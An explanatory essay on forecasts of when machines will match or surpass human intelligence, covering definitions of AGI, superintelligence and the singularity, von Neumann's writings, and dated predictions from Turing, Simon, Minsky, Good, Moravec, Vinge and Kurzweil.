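# When machines will match human intelligence: predictions from von Neumann to Bostrom, the argument from steady improvement, and the dispute over definitions

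## What is being predicted

Since the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and company founders have predicted that machines will equal people in intelligence and then surpass them. Many gave a date, though others did not. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom popular accounts often list first, spoke of technology approaching a "singularity", but there is no record of him giving a date for machine intelligence. By 2026 some people were saying that the singularity had already begun. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that "the singularity is here", in a lecture he published as *In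 which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026).

These people did not all have the same event in mind, and nobody can judge a date without knowing which event it belongs to.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine able to do the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can do. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. Researchers disagree about what test a machine would have to pass, and some have proposed formal definitions of intelligence to settle the matter. "Human level" means performance equal to that of people, but the term is unclear unless it specifies which people and which tasks. For example, a machine could match an average adult and a good tax lawyer years apart.

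Superintelligence is a much higher bar. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted wisdom and skill with people among those fields as well as creative work in science. He left open what such an intellect would run on and whether it would have experiences. He excluded companies and the scientific community. Although they can do things that no individual can, he argued that they are not intellects and that they are worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a conversation.

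"Much smarter" can mean two things, which Vinge had already separated. A mind like ours that merely ran faster would be "weakly" superhuman. "Strong" superhumanity would involve a profound difference beyond speed. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and to consider whether a thousand years of dog life would ever add up to a human insight.

The statistician I. J. Good expected that once machines could design better machines, there would be an intelligence explosion that would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers call the process recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system improves its successor.

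Human-level performance, AGI, superintelligence and an intelligence explosion are easy to confude, but an accounting office can illustrate the differences. If the owner installs software that fills in tax returns as accurately as her best preparer, the software is at human level, but only on one task and compared with one person. It cannot calm an angry client or train an apprentice. A system that could do every desk job in the office, and learn any other desk job in the world, about as well as the people who do those jobs now and for about the same wages, would be AGI. It would not be superintelligence, because the best accountants would still outperform it. It would not necessarily start an intelligence explosion either, because a machine that did AI research as well as an ordinary researcher, for the same salary, would add about as much to research as one more hire.

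Superintelligence could also reach the office without an explosion. Human engineers might ship a slightly better version every year for forty years, until nobody anywhere outdid the software at anything, and at no point would a machine have designed its successor. Self-improvement could likewise begin without AGI. A program that can do nothing except design AI programs might produce a better designer, and that one a better one still, while the office went on doing its books by hand. (The independence is only partial here. Such a loop may stall early, but if it runs the full course that Good described, it ends in superintelligence by definition.)

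A singularity, in the broad sense of a point beyond which human affairs could not go on as we know them, does not require an intelligent machine. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. The town might also have AGI without a singularity. Fees would fall and some of the staff would leave, but a visitor would still recognise the place ten years later.

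Researchers do hold mixed views of this kind. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, separates all these ideas from "takeoff", the passage to superintelligence, which is hard if sudden and soft if gradual. According to the site, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but still expects a slow takeoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist long associated with hard takeoff, now thinks that ordinary improvement by human engineers may produce large enough leaps before self-improvement begins.

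### Three meanings of "singularity"

"Singularity" is the least precise of these terms. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, recalling a conversation with von Neumann, described a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Vinge quoted the passage but thought von Neumann still had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge himself considered the creation of a superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

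In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky complained that people were conflating three separate ideas under the word "singularity". He gave each idea a modest core claim and a strong claim.

Yudkowsky called one view accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up because each advance helps to produce the next, so people are wrong to expect the future to bring only about as much change as they have seen in their own lives. The strong claim is that technology also follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can say "with fair precision" when a given invention will arrive. Yudkowsky's chief example of an advocate was the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil.

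The event horizon, an idea he credited to Vinge, is named after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer sees nothing. Human brains have produced all technology so far. The core claim is that once something smarter produces it, the future will differ in kind from the past, not just in its gadgets. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future, because you would have to be as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as you would have to play as well as the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it would move.

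Another prediction is an intelligence explosion. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Yudkowsky, who counted himself in this camp along with Good, made the stronger claim that each improvement makes possible, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average is *k*, a single improvement leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements in all. The total is 2 if *k* is 0.5 and 10 if *k* is 0.9, and the process then ends. If *k* is above 1, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until it reaches physical limits.

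His main point was that the three core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. Somebody who makes predictions for 2099 by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both of the other schools. The event-horizon school holds that such predictions are impossible, and the explosion school expects progress to be far above the old curve by then.

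The strong form of accelerating change allows a forecaster to predict a date, but only indirectly. A curve of chip speed gives the year in which chips will reach a given speed. To turn that into a year for AGI, the forecaster must also estimate what speed corresponds to a human mind and assume that the software will be ready.

On the event horizon view, forecasters can date the horizon but nothing beyond it. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is a date of this sort. He based it largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, a method of the accelerating-change school.

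The intelligence explosion hypothesis is that runaway growth follows if a machine is good enough at designing machines. It gives no starting date. Even the condition that *k* exceeds 1 does not set a timescale, because it leaves out how long each round takes. In his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom described a scenario in which a self-improving system reaches radical superintelligence within weeks or even hours, but he had to assume that each cycle is faster than the one before. He also allowed that the transition might be gradual.

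The confusion that annoyed Yudkowsky persists. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now in the singularity". According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he described AI as moving along an exponential curve with no single tipping point, which fits the accelerating change school. A year earlier he had written that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", using the vocabulary of the other two schools. News outlets interpreted the podcast remark differently. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took it to mean that the technology can now improve itself. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) took it to mean that progress is too fast for people to predict or control reliably, and warned readers not to treat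 it as confirmation that OpenAI had built AGI.

### Four questions to ask of a prediction

Most of this trouble goes away if we ask of any forecast what will exist, by when, with what probability, and what test would confirm it.

Forecasters leave out the probability surprisingly often, and readers then supply their own. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that his paper "outlines the case for" believing that superhuman AI will arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He gave an event and a deadline but did not say the event was more likely than not, and he later put the chance below one half.

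Clark's lecture of October 2026 is a good example of a vague forecast, partly because he took more care than most. He defined the singularity as the period in which AI raises the pace of science and technology until people struggle to keep up. He said that it began in 2026 and that the whole of science would speed up "in the coming years", but he gave no probability and no test. His evidence included AI-proposed solutions to old mathematical problems, drugs in trials that AI had largely designed, and Anthropic researchers who now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. This evidence bears on whether AI is doing more scientific and technical work, but a listener can't tell from it what would show that the singularity had not begun. Clark could have built a test from his own remark that research productivity has been falling in most countries for half a century,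 for example by forecasting that output per researcher would rise by a stated amount by 2030.

A claim with an exact date can still be vague. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity as of 1 January 2026. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports their evidence: new sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year, and the typical new business using Stripe earned 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. These figures measure business formation rather than machine intelligence. The Collisons described the term "singularity" as "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

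One precise forecast is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) on Metaculus, a website that pools probabilities from its users. It predicts when there will be a single unified software system that meets a list of criteria, each of which at least some people can meet. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a copy of the question with the same title and criteria. One criterion is passing a two-hour Turing test, in which human judges converse with the system and try to tell it from a person. The participants may exchange images and audio as well as text, and the test is "adversarial", meaning that the judges are told to probe.

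These forecasts give a probability distribution over dates. In a copy of the Metaculus page from February 2025, the pooled forecast of 1,499 people put a quarter of the probability before October 2026, half before April 2030 (the median) and three quarters before April 2038, with 1.7% after 2199. If October 2026 passed without such a system, that would not refute the forecast, which gave a 75% chance of a later date. The choice of summary also matters. Manifold shows an expected year, 2036, which is an average, and a small chance of a very late arrival makes an average later but hardly changes the median.

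Precise forecasts can still be inaccurate or unstable. A copy of the Metaculus page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 gives September 2032 as the halfway date, about twenty-nine months later than the pooled estimate of thirteen months before. But because the forecasters gave a date, readers can see that they changed their minds and by how much, which would be impossible if they had only claimed that the singularity is near.

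A forecast can specify an event, a deadline, a probability and a test and still be about the wrong thing. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* reported that, after Altman's podcast, traders on the betting site Polymarket put an 11% chance on OpenAI announcing AGI by the end of 2026. That forecast meets all four criteria, but its test is an announcement, which a company can make without having AGI or withhold after achieving it.

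### Where people disagree

People disagree about the question even when its terms are clear. Some think the date can be estimated from trends in hardware, the measured performance of AI systems or the pooled judgement of forecasters. Others think the date hardly matters, because machines that keep improving must reach the human level sooner or later. Critics of current AI reply that present progress, however quick, does not lead there. Still others think the question is unclear until somebody defines intelligence, since a forecaster who changes the test can change the date without learning anything new about machines.

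## What von Neumann said about accelerating technology and thinking machines

Every claim that von Neumann foresaw the singularity goes back to a single sentence by Ulam, who had known him for twenty-five years. It appears in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), Ulam's memorial article for the American Mathematical Society. Ulam recalled that "one conversation" had centred on the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in how people live, which gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on as before. The sentence comes at the end of a描述 of von Neumann's conversation, after his gossip, his guarded verdicts on other scientists and his worry that people might one day stop valuing abstract science, and just before a paragraph on his sense of humour.

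Ulam gave no date or probability for the singularity, and he did not mention intelligent machines. He also did not say when the conversation took place or which of the two men came up with the word "singularity". He put von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the sentence just before, but not in this one, so the words are Ulam's, and even the opinion may have been partly his.

Ulam did at least keep his original wording. His first draft, included in the letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), already contains the sentence word for word. He sent the draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer at the end of December 1957, warning that he had written it in haste. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word of the article, but he did not say that he had heard von Neumann talk about a singularity, so Ulam remains the only witness to the remark.

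### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

"Singularity" is a mathematical term, and both men were mathematicians. For a growing quantity, it can mean a moment when the formula for the quantity stops giving a finite value. Whether such a moment exists depends on how the growth rate changes with the quantity's size.

Let *x* be the level of technology on some scale, and suppose it grows at a rate proportional to its current level, so that d*x*/d*t* = *kx*. The solution is exponential growth, *x* = *x*₀e^(*kt*), where *x*₀ is the starting level. The level becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date, and no date on the curve is special.

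Now suppose that growth is proportional to the square of the size, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*². The percentage growth rate is then *kx*, which itself rises as technology improves, as if better tools also made every toolmaker faster. Dividing by *x*² and integrating gives 1/*x*₀ − 1/*x* = *kt*, which rearranges to

*x* = *x*₀ / (1 − *k*·*x*₀·*t*).

The denominator reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*k*·*x*₀), so *x* becomes infinite then. With a starting level of 1 and *k* = 0.05 a year, that happens after 20 years.

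| Years | Growth proportional to size | Growth proportional to size squared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 19 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.7 | no finite value |

The exponential curve keeps doubling about every 14 years. The other curve takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, and so on, so it doubles infinitely many times within twenty years.

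There are two reasons to be wary of reading a date off such a curve. After five years the curves differ by only 4%, too little for rough early measurements to distinguish them. The date is also very sensitive to the exponent. Any power of *x* above 1 produces a singularity in finite time, but if growth follows *x* to the power 1.1 instead of 2, with the same *k*, the singularity moves from year 20 to year 200. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, the calculation gives only a date by which the equation must have stopped being true.

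Ulam's phrase "ever accelerating" fits both curves, because an exponential also adds more each year than the year before. His mention of a singularity fits only the second, if he meant it literally, and the word "appearance" suggests that he didn't quite. In complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers, an "essential singularity" is a point around which a function comes as close as you like to every possible value, however small a neighbourhood you take. The function e^(1/*z*) has one at *z* = 0. The curve in the table has a simpler kind of singularity, called a pole. Both men knew the difference, so the phrase may have been a joke between them, but nothing else in the sentence is technical and "essential" probably just meant "fundamental".

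### What he forecast for 1980

Von Neumann's 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* is a much better source for his views on acceleration. He wrote it while he was a member of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, and in it he looked ahead to about 1980.

Von Neumann began by observing that as energy became cheaper, control easier and communication faster, people had mostly done larger things in the same time rather than the same things in less time. He argued that human reaction times and habits fix how long most activities take, so faster technology spreads over a wider area instead. For about a century and a half there had been room for this expansion, which had absorbed the tensions that technology created. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a major military defeat. With nuclear weapons, he thought, every existing nation would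 soon be as fragile in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900. Technology could next expand only to the scale of the whole earth, after which no room would remain.

He expected this crisis to go far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980, and said nobody could know when or how it would end. He thought it presumptuous to say firmly whether there would be a war. The essay therefore does contain a dated forecast of upheaval, but it describes growth running out of space on a planet of fixed size, which is a different problem from a curve that rises to infinity.

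His forecasts for particular technologies varied in accuracy, and he was most wrong about energy. He wrote that in a few decades it might be as free as "the unmetered air", with coal and oil used mainly as raw materials for chemistry. People still burn most of the coal and oil they extract, and nuclear reactors supply around a tenth of the world's electricity.

He also expected people to intervene in the climate within a few decades. One method would be to spread thin layers of coloured matter on ice to make it absorb sunlight and melt, at a cost comparable to building the railways. He thought that hurricanes might be suppressed or at least weakened. Ulam confirms that von Neumann believed this seriously and that the belief grew out of his work on computing the weather. People can now forecast the weather by computer but still cannot control it. They have, however, warmed the planet by accident,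 which von Neumann partly foresaw when he wrote that carbon dioxide from industry might already have raised temperatures by about one degree Fahrenheit.

Von Neumann was right about automation. He had "no doubt" that computers would take over elaborate industrial control, logistics and planning, at a time when a large machine contained 10,000 vacuum tubes. This is the closest he came in the essay to discussing machine intelligence, but it isn't very close, because the computers he described regulate factories while people decide what the factories are for.

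He was also right that more countries would acquire weapons of great destructive power, but the catastrophe he feared did not come. Ulam wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the political events leading to the Second World War, and about its military course, were "amazingly correct". After the war, however, von Neumann wrongly considered another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam suspected that he took too rational a view of history, perhaps because he relied too heavily on game theory, the mathematics of strategy that he had helped to found.

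A similar fault may explain the misses on energy and climate. Von Neumann wrote that once such possibilities became actual, people would exploit them. He was good at judging what physics would allow, and he seems to have paid less attention to whether anybody would find the thing worth the money and the quarrels. (He did say in the same essay that most first guesses about the social effects of new technology are wrong.)

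Von Neumann thought it hopeless to ban dangerous technologies, because the sciences behind them are so entangled that a ban would have to stop all progress. Useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate, and even military secrecy lasts only about five years. A ban would also need a world authority so strong that the underlying problem would already be solved if it existed. He thought abolishing war would be better, but doubted that fear would be enough to bring it about. He concluded that "for progress there is no cure" and that the only safety lay in a long series of small, correct decisions, which would take "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

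Von Neumann was too pessimistic about bans. In 1963 governments agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and in 1972 they agreed to outlaw biological weapons. Both agreements did some good without any world authority. But neither halted the underlying science, which fits his larger point that bans would not.

### Brains, computers and the missing theory

Von Neumann's thoughts on machines and minds come from a different part of his work, the theory of automata. By automata he meant anything that runs by itself according to rules, from a computer to a nervous system. The best source is *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena in September 1948 and edited only slightly for print.

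Von Neumann compared brains with computers by counting switches. A human nervous system has about 10¹⁰ neurons, and the two largest electronic machines of the day had about 20,000 switching elements each. He took 10,000 elements as typical for a machine and estimated that the brain had at least a million times as many. A vacuum tube also took up about a billion times as much space as a neuron and used about a billion times as much energy, though it switched a few thousand times faster. The ENIAC, one of the two largest machines, weighed 30 tons and could hold twenty ten-digit numbers.

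In *Defense in Atomic War*, a short piece from the mid-1950s, von Neumann remarked that the overall capacity of computers had nearly doubled every year since 1945, a thousandfold increase in ten years. Closing the millionfold gap between machines and the brain would take about twenty doublings, so if the trend is extended from 1948, machines match the brain in about 1968. There is no record that von Neumann combined the two figures this way. The calculation is crude, since "capacity" includes speed as well as the number of parts, but later forecasters based their predictions on more careful versions of it.

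His lecture suggests a reason. He thought that components were too big and too unreliable, and that nobody had a proper theory of complicated automata. He did not see the number of parts as the main obstacle. A computer might perform 10¹² operations on one problem, and a single error could ruin the answer. Engineers therefore designed machines to stop and show a fault at once, whereas an animal carries on and repairs itself at leisure. Without "a very advanced and subtle theory", he thought it unlikely that anybody could build machines much more complex than those of 1948, and inconceivable that anybody could build one as complex as a brain.

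Von Neumann's prediction about the size of computers has not held up. He guessed that they would not exceed 10,000 switching elements, or a few times that, as long as the techniques of the day lasted. The techniques changed, and a single chip can now have more than a hundred billion transistors. Engineers developed a good theory of error correction along the way, so he was partly right about what they would need, but it was far from the general theory of brains and machines that he had in mind.

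Von Neumann returned to the comparison in *The Computer and the Brain*, which he wrote for the Silliman Lectures at Yale but became too ill to deliver or finish. It was published in 1958, after his death. He argued that neurons are slow and imprecise but work in enormous numbers at once, while a computer works fast, to many decimal places, and largely one step at a time. In his view, a brain cannot rely on long chains of exact arithmetic because the errors would pile up, so it must use an internal language whose structure differs from that of ordinary logic and mathematics. According to Language Log's *Brain Wars*, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who designed an early learning machine called the perceptron, opened a paper with a passage from these lectures.

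Von Neumann's book is about how brains differ from computers, and it contains no forecast of machines overtaking people. A reader could easily think it does, because the third edition opens with a foreword in which Ray Kurzweil predicts that AI will "ultimately soar past unenhanced human thinking".

### "Tell me precisely"

In one story, von Neumann sounds much more confident about thinking machines. Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, recalled a 1948 talk on computers at Princeton where someone in the audience objected that a mere machine can't really think. Von Neumann replied that if the questioner would say precisely what a machine could not do, "I can always make a machine which will do just that".

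This is weak evidence for von Neumann's exact words. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, who was there, is the only witness, and his story was published fifty-five years later, in a book that came out after he died in 1998. But the idea is certainly von Neumann's, because he explained it at length in Pasadena the same year he made the remark.

Von Neumann's argument rests on a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts about networks of idealised neurons. Each unit has a threshold of 1 or 2 and fires, after a fixed delay, if it receives at least that many exciting signals and no inhibiting signal. A unit with threshold 2 and two exciting inputs therefore computes "A and B". With threshold 1, it computes "A or B", or "A and not B" if input B is inhibiting. Networks of these units can produce any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. So if a critic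 fully describes a task that they claim no mechanism could perform, the description amounts to a plan for a mechanism that performs it.

Von Neumann then described in the lecture what the theorem leaves open. The network might be too big to build. Worse, a full description might not be available. A triangle with straight sides is easy to define, but it is harder to write a definition that also covers triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in them, and triangles that are only a patch of shading. Recognizing triangles is a tiny part of what people do when they see that one thing looks like another. He thought it possible that the shortest description of visual resemblance is the wiring of the visual part of the brain. In that case, no critic could meet the request to "tell me precisely", and the builder would have no simpler description to work from.

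Von Neumann's quip is a good answer to people who say that a machine could never think. It doesn't help predict when one will, because the hard part is describing precisely what the machine must do. Engineers have since avoided part of this difficulty by training networks on examples, from which the networks learn to recognise triangles and faces that nobody has managed to define. This fits von Neumann's suspicion fairly well, since the only full description of what such a network does is the network itself.

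### Machines that make more complicated machines

Von Neumann also wanted to know how animals can produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, through evolution over long periods, more complicated ones. This is puzzling because a machine seems able to make only things simpler than itself, since it has to contain both a complete plan of the product and the equipment to carry out the plan.

His solution was a machine with separate parts. One part builds whatever a coded description specifies, another copies descriptions without interpreting them, and a controller switches between them. When the machine is given a description of itself, it builds a second machine from the description, copies the description, and puts the copy inside the new machine, which can then do the same. Because the description is used twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy, it never has to contain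 a description of itself. If someone adds the plan of another device to the description, the offspring will have that device, and so will its own offspring. Random changes to that part of the description are also inherited.

From this he concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can make only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can make equally or even more complicated ones. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* traces the theory to five lectures he gave at the University of Illinois in 1949, though he had sketched the design in Pasadena the year before. The full treatment is in von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Arthur Burks edited and completed the book nine years after von Neumann's death, so some of the wording may not be von Neumann's, though the idea is. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, adds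 that he wanted the machines to do other useful work besides reproducing, and wanted that work to become more complex as they evolved.

Von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines is the part of his work that most resembles later talk of self-improving AI, but it concerns complexity rather than intelligence. A machine could build a more complicated successor that was no better at anything. His machines copy a plan, sometimes with errors, rather than designing their successors. Selection then preserves the useful errors, a process that took billions of years in nature. The theory's central, theorem-like claim is that complexity can grow in this way, and he gave no timetable for it.

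### How the word reached Vinge

None of this connects machines to a singularity. Vinge made that connection, and many readers first met Ulam's sentence in his 1993 essay. Vinge wrote that Ulam had "paraphrased John von Neumann as saying" it and that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", but Ulam had claimed neither. Vinge then turned immediately to Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine, which makes the three men seem to be developing one idea. Many later retellings kept von Neumann's name but left out Vinge's caution that von Neumann probably had ordinary progress in mind.

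Vinge may not have taken the word from von Neumann. He had used it in print ten years earlier, with a black hole as the comparison. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he said he chose it by analogy with mathematics and physics. He explained that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity breaks down, though nothing need become infinite, and in physics it is a place where the rules change. He listed Ulam's article separately, under an idea to compare with his own, that technical progress may become too complex and rapid to understand.

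Von Neumann's and Vinge's ideas differ in the role they give human reaction times. In von Neumann's 1955 argument, people set the pace, so faster technology spreads outwards until it reaches the limits of the globe. Vinge argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would speed up progress again, and human reaction times would no longer limit it. Vinge expected the human era to end, whereas von Neumann expected the human species to come through "after varying amounts of trouble", as it had before.

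Vinge also wrote that if technology kept advancing and no superhuman mind appeared, there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". That fairly describes the world von Neumann had imagined for the decades after 1955, with free energy and an adjustable climate, and Vinge would not have called it a singularity.

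## The record of dated predictions from Turing to Kurzweil

Unlike von Neumann, several of his contemporaries and successors gave a date for machine intelligence. The first famous dated prediction is in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950). He put aside the question "Can machines think?" as too vague and proposed an imitation game, now known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine.

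In 1950, Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling machine from human after five minutes of questioning. The machine would therefore have to fool interrogators at least 30% of the time, compared with 50% if they were guessing.

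Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his prediction. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He preferred the low end and thought that the brain used most of its storage for visual impressions, so 10⁹ digits should be enough for conversation. Engineers could already build storage for 10⁷. The remaining problem was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would produce about 10⁹ digits, if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method, and suggested writing a simple program like a child's mind and then teaching it.

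Turing was right about the hardware. An ordinary desktop computer sold in 2000 had about 10⁹ bits of working memory, but no program of the time could play the imitation game nearly as well as he had predicted. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute, three-party tests in which interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, after the researchers had told it to play an introverted young person. Interrogators took Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, for the human 56% of the time. Llama's 405 billion parameters take up about six trillion bits at the usual precision, thousands of times the storage Turing had allowed. Machines therefore met his standard a quarter of a century late and with far more storage. Engineers built them by training, which is closer to Turing's idea of a child machine than to his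 idea of sixty programmers writing the code.

Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He did not say how to check this prediction. An opinion poll might have worked, but he had opened the paper by calling it absurd to settle the meaning of "think" with a Gallup poll.

### The predictions of the 1960s

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. He based this mainly on the success of early programs. He and Allen Newell had built one that proved theorems in logic and another meant to solve problems of any kind. But these programs worked on small, exactly stated problems, and most human work isn't like that. Simon's deadline passed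 in 1985, and in 2026 no machine can yet do everything a plumber or a nurse does. In 1958, he and Newell had also predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but that took thirty-nine.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He didn't say what would count as solving it. On any ordinary reading he was wrong, because a generation later, in the mid-1990s, computers still could not hold a conversation or reliably recognise a cat in a photograph. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but he later disputed the quotation.

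I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 1966). He meant a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, which is harder to build than what Simon or Minsky predicted. Nobody built one, but Good's miss counts against him less than Simon's does because Good claimed only better-than-even odds.

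### Dates from the price of computing

The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to calculate when machines would match human intelligence. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the early 1970s his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were powerful enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec was working on computer vision, and his computer was far too slow to do even that in real time. He concluded that the field needed much faster hardware and set out to estimate how much faster.

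The clearest version of his method is in Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 10¹⁴. He extrapolated the fall in the price of computing and concluded that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s.

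The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is scaling up from the retina to the brain. He scaled by volume because brain neurons tend to be larger than retinal ones. Scaling by neuron count, using his own figures of 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, gives 10¹² instructions per second, a hundredth of his estimate. He checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the estimated power of a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent evidence for that fraction.

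A hundredfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the predicted date by only about ten years if computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months. Moravec's estimate rose by that much, from 10¹² operations a second in 1974 to 10¹³ in *Mind Children* (1988) and 10¹⁴ in 1998. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could deliver the hardware in about ten years, and by the end of the decade he was allowing twenty years with the resources of a weapons laboratory. From 1988 he assumed no special effort, and his predicted date stayed close to 2030.

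His forecast of computing speed was good. A graphics card that Nvidia sold for about $1,600 in 2022 does roughly 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. He was much less accurate about memory. He expected a computer as powerful as the brain to have 100 terabytes, in line with the historical ratio of memory to speed, but the card has 24 gigabytes.

In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that robot brains running at 100 trillion instructions a second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. He expected intelligence to arrive later than the hardware, so this forecast is separate from his hardware forecast and remains open.

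Vinge used the same hardware trend for his window of 2005 to 2030. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results "in thirty years" for thirty years. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge described, most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority thought the gap might be a factor of ten billion, because a single neuron might do far more computing than people generally believed.

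Vinge also said that if he was wrong, he would expect engineers to fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, and performance to begin leveling off in the early 2000s. Processor clock speeds did stall around 2005, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip and total performance kept rising. This removes one reason to doubt his forecast but does not confirm it, since better hardware need not produce a superhuman mind.

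### Kurzweil's two dates

Ray Kurzweil's best-known forecasts are that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045. He gave both in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept the dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), by which time many AI researchers had moved their own forecasts closer to his.

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $20,000 on the 2029 date. Under their rules, judges question each candidate for two hours, a much harder test than Turing's five minutes. The result Jones and Bergen reported therefore doesn't win the bet.

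The 2045 date is harder to score. Kurzweil defined the singularity as a period of such rapid change that human life would be irreversibly transformed, but he chose the year by estimating computing power. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s. At that price, spending a trillion dollars a year would add 10³⁵ calculations a second annually. He put a human brain at 10¹⁶ and rounded the population to ten billion, which gives 10²⁶ for all human brains together. The machines built in one year would have a billion times that computing power.

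| Forecaster | Prediction | Date | Main ground | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Machine fools interrogators at least 30% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Storage estimate and judgement | Failed; machines did it by 2025 |
| Turing, 1950 | People speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction | 2000 | Judgement | Cannot be scored: no test |
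| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Early programs | Failed |
| Good, 1966 | Ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | 2000 | Judgement | Did not happen |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Early programs and judgement | Failed on any ordinary reading, though he gave no test |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-equivalent computing power for $1,000 | 2030 | Hardware trend | Speed reached early, on his estimate of 10¹³ |
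| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap computers match the brain's power | 2020s | Hardware trend | Speed roughly reached; memory far short |
| Moravec, *Rise of the Robots* | Robot brains start to rival human intelligence | 2050 | Hardware trend | Open; no exact test |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Hardware trend | Open until the end of 2030; no exact test |
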